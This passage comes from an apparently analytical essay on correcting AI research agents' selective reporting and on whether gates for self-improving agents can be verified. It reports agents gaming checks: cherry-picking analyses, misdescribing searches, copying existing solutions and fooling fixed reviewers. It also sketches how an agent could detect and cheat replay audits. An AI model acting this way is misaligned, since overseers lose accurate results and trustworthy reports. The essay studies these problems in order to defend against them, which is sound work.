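The correction is larger when the choice of an analysis depends more on that analysis's own result. It is therefore smaller for searching all 108 regressions for the most negative result than for the last rule, even though the search sounds worse. In the search, Luna chose the named analysis in only 16% of favourable subsamples and 12% of the rest, because when the named analysis looked good, some other regression usually looked even better. Under the last rule, it chose the named analysis in 99% of favourable subsamples and fewer than 5% of the others.

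### Why agents' own corrections fail

Agents often try to correct for their own searches, usually with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction is less strict but treats the smallest p-value the same way. Both are valid only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the agent might have reported.

The lists that agents make don't meet this condition. On the minimum wage, Sol counted 26 tests and applied the Holm correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer significant. When the researchers reran Sol on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Depending on the kind of subsample, 25% to 36% of the reruns chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. A complete list would have included at least the 129 different analyses found across the reruns,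 but a Bonferroni correction for only 38 tests raises 0.027 to the maximum of 1.

Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect, Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. With Sol's corrections, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant. When the researchers instead corrected each p-value by ranking it among those from no-effect trials in which Sol had reported the same analysis, 39 remained significant.

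Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a reliable correction, as Neufeld and colleagues show with a simulated contest in which one candidate is truly better than the rest. They put a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval around the winner's score. The interval contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate had won. Bonferroni controls errors on average over everything an agent might report, so its intervals can be too wide when the agent chooses well and too narrow when it chooses badly.

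### How unusual is the claim?

Miao and colleagues ask a different question, namely how extreme a claim is compared with the results that other reasonable analyses of the same data would give. Their answer is the m-value, short for "multiverse value". If t is the reported result, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

They estimate these shares with a method called Agentic Bootstrap:

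1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents take on each persona, and the system logs every analysis they try, including those they don't report.
3. Other agents check the analyses, repair faulty statistics and discard any analysis with a major error.
4. The remaining results form the reference distribution, and the m-value shows how far out the claim lies.

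On immigration, 60 agents produced the 4,392 analyses in the reference distribution for about $100. Miao and colleagues compared these with 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the human analyses had been random draws from the same distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results.

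Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people analyse data differently from agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried, and a team with an unusual but better method would get a low m-value too. The 897 analyses also aren't independent. Each team contributed about 21 on average, so a few teams could account for many of the extreme results.

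The m-value also depends on who is in the reference group. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make extreme negative results look ordinary, with no change in the data. Replacing Claude Code with Codex made little difference. The two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. But newer models seem to ignore personas, so they might produce a narrower range of analyses and make more human results look extreme.

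A high m-value isn't evidence that a claim is true. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a significant negative effect of immigration and a significant positive one could both count as unremarkable.

### Choosing between the three corrections

| | Sample splitting | Replay correction | m-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the chosen analysis hold up on unused data? | How much did the result influence the choice of analysis? | How unusual is the result among reasonable analyses? |
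| Agent runs | One | 240 to 3,000 extra runs per finding so far | About 60 per question, shared by all claims |
| Data given up | Often half | None, but some loss of power | None |
| Main assumptions | The two parts are independent, and nobody has used the second | The agent behaves in a stable way and describes its analysis truthfully | The logged analyses are a fair sample of reasonable ones |

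The methods can give conflicting results for the same finding. Luna's immigration result had a multiplier of 2.42, which is clear evidence of selection. Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for it, using 811 analyses from other Luna runs. About 12% of those analyses were at least as negative, giving an unremarkable m-value of 0.23. Luna had selected a strong result, but other Luna runs often found results at least as strong.

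By contrast, the seed merchant would choose the sign test whatever the data showed, so his multiplier would be 1, and the test would probably succeed again on a second batch of plants. He would pass both the replay and splitting checks. But if most analysts would use the size of the height differences, his result might count as unusual by the m-value.

Replay correction is also by far the most expensive method. At the price per run that Miao and colleagues paid for a different agent, 240 replays would cost about $400 and the 3,000 used for the minimum wage about $5,000. The method assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data. A user who rewords the request after each disappointing answer does some of the selecting, and replaying only the final prompt won't capture that.

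For most studies with plenty of data, splitting seems the better default because it takes little compute and requires little trust in the agent. Replay makes more sense when the data are scarce, as with a survey of 46 countries, or when the agent has already seen all the data. But its estimates are less reliable on small datasets.

### If the agent expects a replay

Gunsilius and colleagues hid the replays from the agents. Each copy started in an identical folder and couldn't see the other runs, and the logs from the immigration study contain no sign that the agents had noticed the missing countries. We therefore can't tell from their results what an agent would do if it expected to be replayed.

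Such an agent could easily cheat at the matching step, where each copy sees the original analysis after choosing its own and judges whether the two match. If the copies always answered "yes", the multiplier would be 1 and there would be no correction. The obvious defence is to have a different model compare the analyses, as the researchers did for the minimum wage, where Sol checked Luna's answers.

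Cheating through the choice of analysis would be harder, because a copy has no access to the original's choice. But the agent might recognise a replay from the size of the dataset. It could then search for significant results on full-sized data and use a standard analysis whenever the data looked like a subsample. If the search happened to favour that standard analysis, the replays would make the choice look independent of the result.

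An agent might also respond to correction by searching less for false positives, as its designers want. If they rewarded it for low corrected p-values, and the correction worked, such searching would not increase its reward on average. However, the agent would still have a reason to commit in advance to methods biased towards significant results.

### From p-values to rewards

Replay correction works because a valid p-value has a known distribution when there is no effect. Scores and rewards have no such standard distribution, so it is harder to know what result to expect without selection.

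Designers can partly correct validation scores for biased selection if they know roughly how noisy the scores are. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the winning candidate contained its true value less than 1% of the time when there were no real differences between candidates, and 89% of the time when the differences were large. An interval that accounts for the selection would contain the true value 90% of the time.

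However, Sood shows that the lower end of such an interval falls towards minus infinity as the gap between the winner and the runner-up closes. A research agent that makes many small changes to one solution will often have near-ties at the top, so the interval would give almost no information about how good the winner is. Scoring the winner once on held-out data would be more informative. Neither approach would remove a bias built into the scorer.

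The m-value requires only a reference group, so it is easier to apply in other settings. Miao and colleagues suggest using it when an AI evaluation depends on the choice of benchmark or metric. For example, if a company reported an unusually high score, agents could generate other reasonable evaluations of the same model and see where that score falls among them. The scores would first have to be put on a common scale.

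If an agent learns its own reward, researchers could detect rigging by replaying the agent in a simulation. They could change what each parent will say and count how often the child asks the one who will say "banker". Correcting the child's goal is harder, because somebody would have to decide what that goal should have been, which is the same problem as choosing the default policy in the envelope repair. Outside a simulation, researchers usually can't replay the agent, because its first question may already have changed the people it learns from.

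## Who checks the mechanism that does the checking?

Every mechanism described so far relies on a judge, such as a scoring program, a reviewer or a statistical test. The judge also turns data into a conclusion, so it has its own inference method, which may be wrong or biased. Designers can add a second judge to check the first, but then they need a reason to trust the second.

No automatic check can be right about every program. A check can be guaranteed correct on narrower questions, such as whether a change raises the score on a fixed test, but someone still has to decide whether the test measures the right thing.

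### What a perfect gate would do

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the gate of a self-improving agent, which is the program that decides whether to accept a proposed replacement. It treats the current agent, p, and the replacement, q, as computer programs. Each has a true score, J, which measures how good it is but may be impossible to compute. The gate examines p and q and always stops with either "accept" or "reject".

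A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, so that J(q) > J(p) whenever it accepts. It is complete if it accepts every real improvement. Either property is easy alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can have both if the agents can be any programs.

### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

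The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

| Gate's answer | True score of q | Result |
|---|---|---|
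| Accept | 0 | The gate accepted a change that is no improvement, so it isn't sound |
| Reject | 1 | The gate rejected a real improvement, so it isn't complete |

The gate always stops, so q does too, and the gate is wrong about q whichever answer it gives. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program like q can run the gate on q's own code.

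The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Success rates on benchmarks and expected rewards in an environment both qualify.

By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a certain property, if some programs have the property and others don't. Being better than p is one such property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also shows how to build, for any particular gate, a candidate that defeats it.

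The recipe also works against a system with an apparently easier job. Suppose a searcher can read the code that generates a list of proposals, and only has to find one improvement whenever the list contains one. Someone can write a list in which only one candidate could be an improvement. That candidate outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. The searcher therefore gets no improvement by picking it, and misses the only one in the list by not picking it.

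### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Randomizing the gate doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. Because it always stops, it can flip only a limited number of coins for each pair. Another program could run through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept whenever that probability is at least half. This program would never be wrong and would use no randomness, so the first proof rules it out.

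Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, so the gate still isn't right about every program. An agent may also learn to predict a hidden gate's decisions from earlier ones or from a reviewer's comments. A gate with a memory has the same limit, because in each memory state it acts as an ordinary gate, and some candidate defeats it.

These arguments concern whether a perfect gate exists, but designers may not need one. A candidate that would defeat a hidden gate does no harm if no agent can find it. This seems to be why AIRA2's hidden labels were useful, though nobody proved that its scoring was right about every possible solution.

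### What a time limit restores

Moser and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose the designers run each program for at most T steps, count only successes within those steps, consider at most B proposals, and limit the time for generating each one. A searcher can then test the proposals and return the first one that beats p on this bounded score. The search always finishes, any proposal it returns raises the bounded score, and it finds an improvement if the B proposals contain one.

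The candidate q no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search within its own run. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0. The step limit can differ from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate it beforehand.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment, if the environment is simple enough to calculate exactly. But an agent that can see any of 10 things at each of 20 steps has up to 10^20 possible histories. Designers would have to sample from these, so the design would again be subject to luck and overfitting, as with any finite test.

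### How the score can rise while the agent gets worse

The bounded score is a proxy, and a gate that is perfect for the proxy can still approve a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues give a general construction of such a series. In its version with six tasks and three updates, the original agent solves every task but always runs over the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task but unable to solve another.

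| Agent | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each one raises the proxy score. Nobody has tried to deceive it, and none of the agents refers to the gate. The updates are harmful only if late answers have some value. If users would never wait past the time limit, the last agent really is the best.

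Moser and colleagues suggest keeping a short time limit for routine checks and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. Under the longer limit, the original agent would score 6 and the latest agent 3. But the latest agent scores 3 under either limit, so the designers would notice the loss only if they had kept the original agent for comparison.

The same series of updates would also get past the longer limit if the slow answers arrived just after the new deadline. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the agent adapted to the schedule of re-evaluations.

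### Accepting only proofs

Designers can also give up completeness and insist on soundness. In a proof-carrying design, each proposed change comes with a proof that it is an improvement, and the gate only has to check the proof. If the proof system never proves anything false, the gate never accepts a bad change.

Such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Under the simple score above, a proof that q beats p has to show that p scores 0, and p may score 0 because it runs forever. If a proof system could prove this for every such program, anyone could find out whether a program scores 1 by running it while searching for a proof that it scores 0, since one of the two would eventually succeed. No algorithm can do this for every program, so some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of these, because designers could add a finite number to the gate as a list, and the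 gate would then miss none.

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives the machine axioms that describe its hardware, starting code, environment and utility function. The machine then searches for a proof that switching to new code immediately has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The expected utility of continuing includes the chance of finding better code later, so a change that passes this test is the best choice available, according to the axioms. The machine needn't calculate either utility exactly. It might prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

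A Gödel machine has no permanent checker above it, because a change can replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber argues that this doesn't lead to an endless series of checkers, because a proof that a change is good already covers the change's effects on all later changes. The levels are therefore "collapsed into one".

But the proof guarantees an improvement only if the axioms are correct. If an axiom wrongly describes the pump program's sensor as wired in reverse, the machine can validly prove that a harmful change is an improvement. The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms don't contradict each other, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

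A related result, Löb's theorem, limits what such a system can prove about its own proofs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof of it, then it can prove the statement. Suppose a system could prove that all its proofs are reliable. This would cover any proof that 1 = 2, so by Löb's theorem the system could prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore can't prove that its own proofs are always right. For the same reason, it can't approve a more powerful successor simply because the successor will also act only on proofs.

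Schmidhuber thinks the limits of proof shouldn't worry us, because if there is no proof that a change is useful, humans can't do much either. This seems too pessimistic. People often adopt a change because it did well in tests, even though they can't prove it is useful.

### Replacing the proof with a test

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The designers set a limit, such as 5%, on the probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't raise a stated score. They divide this limit among the tests. Under one schedule, test k gets 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the shares never add up to more than 5%.

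The evaluator, the fresh data, the testing code and the record of the error budget are in a protected layer that the agent can't change. This precaution is sensible because auditors have found tampering in self-improving systems. Changing the layer requires a separate argument that the new version is valid, so the guarantee depends on people getting that argument right.

The tests quickly become stricter, as the allowed significance level falls from 2.5% for the first to 0.045% for the tenth. With 200 examples and one of the tests that Wu and colleagues describe, a candidate would have to beat the current agent by more than 19 percentage points to pass the first test and 28 points to pass the tenth.

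Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how much this caution can hold an agent back. Their agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, on three benchmarks and with two language models. The researchers used 300 held-out examples to judge which changes were real improvements. These are averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model:

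| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Real improvements accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: accept any higher validation score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE: limit the error in each round | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST: limit the share of bad changes among those accepted | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, first version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
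| Wu and colleagues' method, second version | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first column of results measures how far each gate falls short of soundness, and the second measures how close it comes to completeness. Wu and colleagues' method made no mistakes, but its first version accepted only three changes in all the runs and its second accepted none.

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues designed, made far fewer mistakes than the greedy gate, but its final gain was only 1.2 points higher. With five runs per combination, that difference could be due to chance. The bad changes that the greedy gate accepted seem to have done little lasting damage here, perhaps because it also accepted half of the good ones.

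TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings used, it ensures that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower the score by 10 points or more. It also requires the designers to assume a limit on how much reusing validation examples inflates the scores. Gao and colleagues have no way to work out the right limit from the data, so someone has to judge whether the assumed limit is reasonable.

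Over a very long run, staying safe can mean giving up much more progress. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe using features that overlap between the two groups. Suppose the group averages are one standard deviation apart, and the designers will tolerate an average of one unsafe acceptance over the whole run, even if every proposal is unsafe. By Scrivens's formula, if every proposal were instead safe, the gate could accept about 9 in a run of 100, 18 in a run of 1,000, or 87 in a run of a million.

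A gate that proves changes safe avoids this trade-off, because it never accepts an unsafe one. If it could prove half of the safe changes safe, it would accept 500,000 out of a million. But Scrivens's calculation for classifiers assumes they never get better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. If the averages for the two groups were five standard deviations apart, the same formula would allow about 600,000. Designers who can't get proofs can still make progress by collecting more evidence about each change.

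### Towers of checkers

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that designers can't get a complete guarantee by having a second AI system check the first and a third check the second. A checker much simpler than the system it checks will miss some failures, while one able to represent everything the system might do is itself a general program, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. If that checker can also modify itself, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will keep working after its next change. In any finite series of such checkers, the last one is unchecked.

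The argument shows that no single algorithm can settle every case, but people may still be able to verify a particular checker. Designers can choose a top-level checker that is short, never modifies itself and tests only something narrow, such as whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. People can then examine it closely. Because it is so narrow, however, it can't determine whether the proof is about the right thing.

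Gumbau Mezquita also shows why a clean test record doesn't prove that a system works. Suppose a system passes tests 0 to t at stage t but would fail test t + 1. At the next stage the designers add that test, and the system has changed just enough to pass it but would fail the one after. The system is faulty at every stage even though it passes every test it is given. Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident, but an observer who sees only the test results can't tell it apart from one that works.

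### Methods that recommend themselves

Philosophers met the same regress when they asked how to choose an inference method. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis pointed out that we want to choose the most accurate method, but we need a method to estimate each one's accuracy. He compared this to deciding which consumer magazine to trust when every magazine ranks consumer magazines.

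Lewis called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He thought we should use only immodest methods, because someone who trusts a method that rates a rival higher should switch to the rival. But immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrowed the example of a fortune teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether it is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself first for 28 years in a row and should apply its usual standards to itself. But the magazine's advice would be incoherent if it recommended one toaster and also told readers to follow a rival magazine that recommends another, because nobody could follow both recommendations.

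Lewis tested his requirement on a family of methods for predicting what kind of thing will come next. Suppose there are k kinds, and n of the s things seen so far belong to a certain kind. The probability that the next thing is of that kind is:

(n + λ/k) / (s + λ)

The number λ sets how cautious the method is. If every ball is either red or blue and the first is red, the probability that the next is red is 56% with λ = 8, 67% with λ = 2, and 100% with λ = 0.

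Using a standard measure of squared error, Lewis calculated that exactly one method in the family recommends itself. When all the balls so far are the same colour, that method is the one with λ = 0, which is absurd because after one ball it assigns probability 1 to the second being the same colour. Lewis kept his requirement and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or considering a wider family of methods. A reply the next year argued that he had set up the equations wrongly and that, once they are corrected, every acceptable method in the family recommends itself. If so, the requirement doesn't help anyone choose between them.

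Either way, self-endorsement doesn't identify the accurate method. The pump program shows why. When the sensor shows 1, method A gives an 80% chance that the pump is sound and method B gives 20%. Each method can estimate the average squared error of both answers:

| Who estimates the error | Error of A's answer | Error of B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Method B | 0.52 | 0.16 |

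Each method comes out best by its own estimate, and by the same margin, as it should under a proper scoring rule. Choosing the method with the best self-rating would be worse than useless, because it would favour overconfidence. The more confidence a method assigns to its answer, the smaller the expected error it calculates, whether or not that confidence is justified.

A bad self-rating, however, is informative. If a scorer rates another scorer above itself, designers have a reason to replace the first one or find out which of its judgements is wrong.

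### What an outside check adds

To choose between A and B, someone has to open some pumps. If the sensor works as A assumes and a mechanic opens ten pumps that showed 1, there is a 97% chance that most of them will be sound, which would favour A. The result doesn't depend on what either method predicts about itself.

The mechanic may be wrong too, so the regress partly remains, but she doesn't have to be perfect. If she misjudges one pump in ten at random, she will still call 74% of the pumps sound on average, and her results will still favour A. The check fails if her errors lean towards the answer that serves the program's goal, for instance because she earns a bonus for every sound pump. It can also fail if the program chooses which pumps she opens.

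An outside check's errors must not depend on the selector's interests, and the selector must not control what gets checked. Several imperfect checks can be enough if they fail for different reasons. For example, a mechanic could inspect a pump, and someone else could run it for a day. An AI data analyst's conclusions might be tested against a new wave of a survey or an experiment that the agent had no part in designing. If neither is possible, a second analysis of the same data can expose some mistakes, but it may share the first analyst's bias.

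### What the theorems mean in practice

The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible program. They don't show that self-improvement fails or that useful gates can't exist. Anyone who claims that a gate is reliable should therefore state which changes the claim covers, what score the gate uses and how long it runs each test. Designers can then look for harm outside those limits, such as the slow answers in the six-task example.

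The theorems also don't predict how often a gate will fail. The greedy gate's error rate of 45.6% came from noisy scores and reused data, and no agent needed a program like q to produce it. For current systems, better data and stricter tests will probably prevent more mistakes than protection against self-referential programs. This could change as agents get better at predicting the gates that evaluate them.

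Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't purely automatic. But human judgement can still be unreliable, and reviewers passed most of the slanted reports in Miao and colleagues' experiment. An agent that could predict a reviewer's decisions could also write a proposal that is bad whenever the reviewer accepts it, just as q is bad whenever the gate accepts it. A person can improve on an automatic gate by finding evidence that the agent didn't supply, for example by opening the pump, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's report doesn't have this advantage.

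## What speaks against imposing a constraint?

Every check on how a system chooses its methods takes time and money. A rule that keeps a system from choosing methods that make it look good can also keep it from choosing better ones. A fixed scorer may become useless as the system improves. And if designers can train a system to choose well, they may not need the rule.

### When the right method depends on the data

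*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research, where the question is whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the purity of the sample, meaning its share of cancer cells. A linear regression finds a highly significant link, but only because a few tumours have extreme values. A Spearman test, which uses only the rank order of the values, finds no significant link. An analyst who had registered the regression before seeing the data would have followed every rule and still reported a false finding.

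A system that is free to choose its method may still choose a bad one, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could have used any test on these data, but it ran the regression even though it had detected the outliers.

A contrasting simulated example in the same paper compares the response times of two groups of servers over 200 requests, a few of which were very slow. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives a p-value of 0.071. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and suits such lopsided data better, gives 0.018. But an analyst could switch to the Mann-Whitney test either because it suits the data better or just to get a significant result, and a reader of the final report couldn't tell which.

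Designers can allow for some of this by registering a rule instead of a test, such as "use ranks if the data contain extreme values". But a rule covers only the problems that somebody foresaw. Designers could also treat the whole agent, including its prompt, as the rule and run it on null data. If it reported false effects only 5% of the time, they could let it inspect anything. GPT-6-Luna, at 98%, would fail this check badly. The null data would also need the same outliers and other oddities as the real data, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows what those are.

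### Limiting methods and limiting judgement

These examples count against limits on which methods a system may use. They count much less against limits on how somebody judges the system's choice. Designers often have both options:

| System | Limit on methods | Limit on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | It must run the registered test | It may run any test, but the finding must hold up on unused data |
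| Research agent | It may only adjust the settings of an approved model | It may write any code, but hidden labels decide the score |
| Self-improving agent | It may make only changes it can prove are improvements | It may make any change that passes a test on fresh data |

A limit on methods can rule out the best answer. In the extreme case, a gate that accepts only proven improvements must miss infinitely many others. A limit on how results are judged leaves every method available, but the evidence it requires takes resources. Sample splitting and AIRA2's protocol, for example, both hold back data that could otherwise improve the result.

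The case against constraints is therefore strongest when data are scarce, as in the immigration survey. The designers might have to choose between registering a test that may be wrong for the data and letting the system choose its own test, which they can correct for only roughly.

### Scorers that go stale

A limit on judgement also has to keep working as the system improves. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward can do this for coding agents, because a stronger agent is better at finding ways to raise the proxy score without raising the true score.

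The evidence comes from training agents to fix faults in real software. The researchers had already removed later fixes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but in 4.3% of runs the agent still looked up an existing solution. Those runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training on the test results would reward looking up solutions. When the researchers added a check on task quality and a monitor for the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

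This is good evidence that designers need to update their scorers, but not that the agent should choose its own scorer, because people made these updates.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and let the system develop its own evaluators. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too. The system keeps an archive of workspaces. In the paper-writing version, each workspace contains a writer, a reviewer and a "meta-agent" that can edit all the code in it, including its own. The search works as follows:

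1. The system freezes one reviewer, which judges every writer's papers until the next checkpoint.
2. Meta-agents edit promising workspaces, which produces new writers and new reviewers.
3. The system tests the new reviewers on an "anchor", a fixed set of papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
4. At the checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. If there is a tie, the current one stays.
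5. After a change of reviewer, the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

The anchor score is a deliberately low estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. It is the 5th percentile of the plausible values, given the reviewer's results so far. A reviewer that is right on 9 papers out of 10 scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 out of 100 scores about 0.73. Using a low estimate makes it harder for a reviewer to win through a short lucky streak.

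In an ablation that kept the same reviewer throughout, the writer learned to get all 75 of its validation papers accepted, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor.

The main experiments compared the system with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators never change. These are the results for the best agents from each search on data that neither had used:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
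|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Tasks passed, out of 28 | 21 (75.0%) | 23 (82.1%) |
| Coding exercises | Tasks passed, out of 166 | 116 (69.9%) | 119 (71.7%) |
| Writing papers | Average acceptance rate from four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |
| Reviewing papers | Agreement with human decisions on 100 papers | 88% | 84% |

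The coding gains were two and three tasks, which could easily be luck. The proof marks have standard errors of about 0.4, and the evolving system had searched about four times as long as the other system. With a similar amount of search, both systems scored 3.73.

The result for writing papers is much larger, and most of it remains at equal cost (38.8%). One of the four reviewers came from the evolving system itself, but the gap is still wide without it (43.7% to 25.7%). However, no person read the papers, and the AI reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%.

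The comparison also had a weak baseline. The fixed reviewer that guided HGM-H's writer agreed with human decisions only 63% of the time and accepted 13% of human papers. The evolving system may have won because its reviewers were better, not because they kept changing. A search guided from the start by one of the good reviewers would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the anchor is itself a constraint

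The anchor check is a meta-level mechanism. The system can rewrite its reviewers but can't change the anchor, the rule for comparing reviewers, or the scoring code. The meta-agent never receives the validation results that determine which reviewer takes over. So Iacob and colleagues removed a limit on which evaluator the system may use but kept a strict limit on how it judges evaluators.

Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every reviewer's estimated score is within η of its exact score on the anchor, a replacement that passes the check can be at most 2η worse than the reviewer it replaces. With estimates accurate to 5 percentage points, one change could lower accuracy by up to 10 points. The guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor, and they acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes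 another system with a changing scorer, and that system's guarantee also depends on an anchor.

The anchor can also become outdated, because it contains human-written papers while the reviewers increasingly judge AI-written ones. The reviewer that HGM-H developed accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by collecting the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and giving later reviewers credit for rejecting them. Accuracy on human-written papers made up three-quarters of the new score, and rejecting the collected AI-written papers made up the rest. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, about 30%, but its agreement with human decisions fell to 80%.

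It is unclear whether this made the reviewer fairer, because nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance. People decided to count rejecting them as good, and how much weight to give it. If the system had controlled those decisions, it could have rewarded its reviewers for leniency instead.

Holding evidence outside the search also takes many tasks. Of the 225 coding exercises, the meta-agent could see results on only 10. Another 49 guided the selection, and the remaining 166 were for the final test. The software engineering benchmark had 113 tasks, which left 28 for the final test, so each task was worth 3.6 percentage points and the headline result depends on two tasks.

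Designers can update an anchor without losing track of progress. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping the old reference and rescoring saved versions of the system with both the old and the new one. Saved versions don't change, so any change in their scores must come from the scorer. The paper also recommends separating the evaluators that select updates from the external references that assess safety.

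### Training agents to choose the right test

Designers might avoid much of this by training agents to choose methods well. Miao, Mu and colleagues built P-Bench to measure how well agents do this. It contains 425 statistical tasks from economics, biology and medicine, each with a question and a dataset but no named test. The agent picks a test, runs it and reports a p-value and a conclusion, which the researchers compare with a hidden answer from an expert-checked analysis. The tasks require 17 types of test, and no type accounts for more than 19% of the tasks, so an agent can't succeed by always using the same one.

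A conclusion can be right by luck, since the only options are "significant" and "not significant". The strict measure therefore also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.03, for instance, it accepts values from about 0.008 to 0.05. Fisher-R1 is a pair of small models that the researchers trained for these tasks:

| Model | Easy tasks: right conclusion | Easy tasks: strict | Hard tasks: right conclusion | Hard tasks: strict |
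|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Small model before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1, same size (7 billion parameters) | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Fisher-R1, larger version (14 billion) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Training let a small model match GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model from March 2026. But on hard tasks, even the best model tested reached a valid conclusion with roughly the right p-value only a third of the time. Newer models may do better.

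Much of the improvement came from completing more analyses. In one run on all 425 tasks, failures to complete the analysis fell from 185 to 36, and outright errors in choosing the method fell from 50 to 29. The second drop understates the improvement in choosing methods, because the untrained model often failed before its choice mattered. Among completed analyses, these errors fell from about 21% to 7%.

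The training reward depends mostly on how close the reported p-value is to the correct one, so it gives the agent no incentive to favor a particular conclusion. If the correct value is 0.30, an agent that reports it earns a reward of 1, while an agent that finds an analysis with a more impressive p-value of 0.01 earns about 0.19.

This works only because the researchers had the answers. They generated 8,642 artificial tasks, ran the correct method on each and hid the result from the agent. Training an agent to be honest therefore requires a trusted scorer, even if designers remove it afterwards. The scorer must also read the answers correctly. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a program that took the last number in an agent's output as its answer. Replacing that program added 60 percentage points to the share of correct answers recognised. An agent's own account can't replace the scorer,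 as Luna's misleading description of its search showed.

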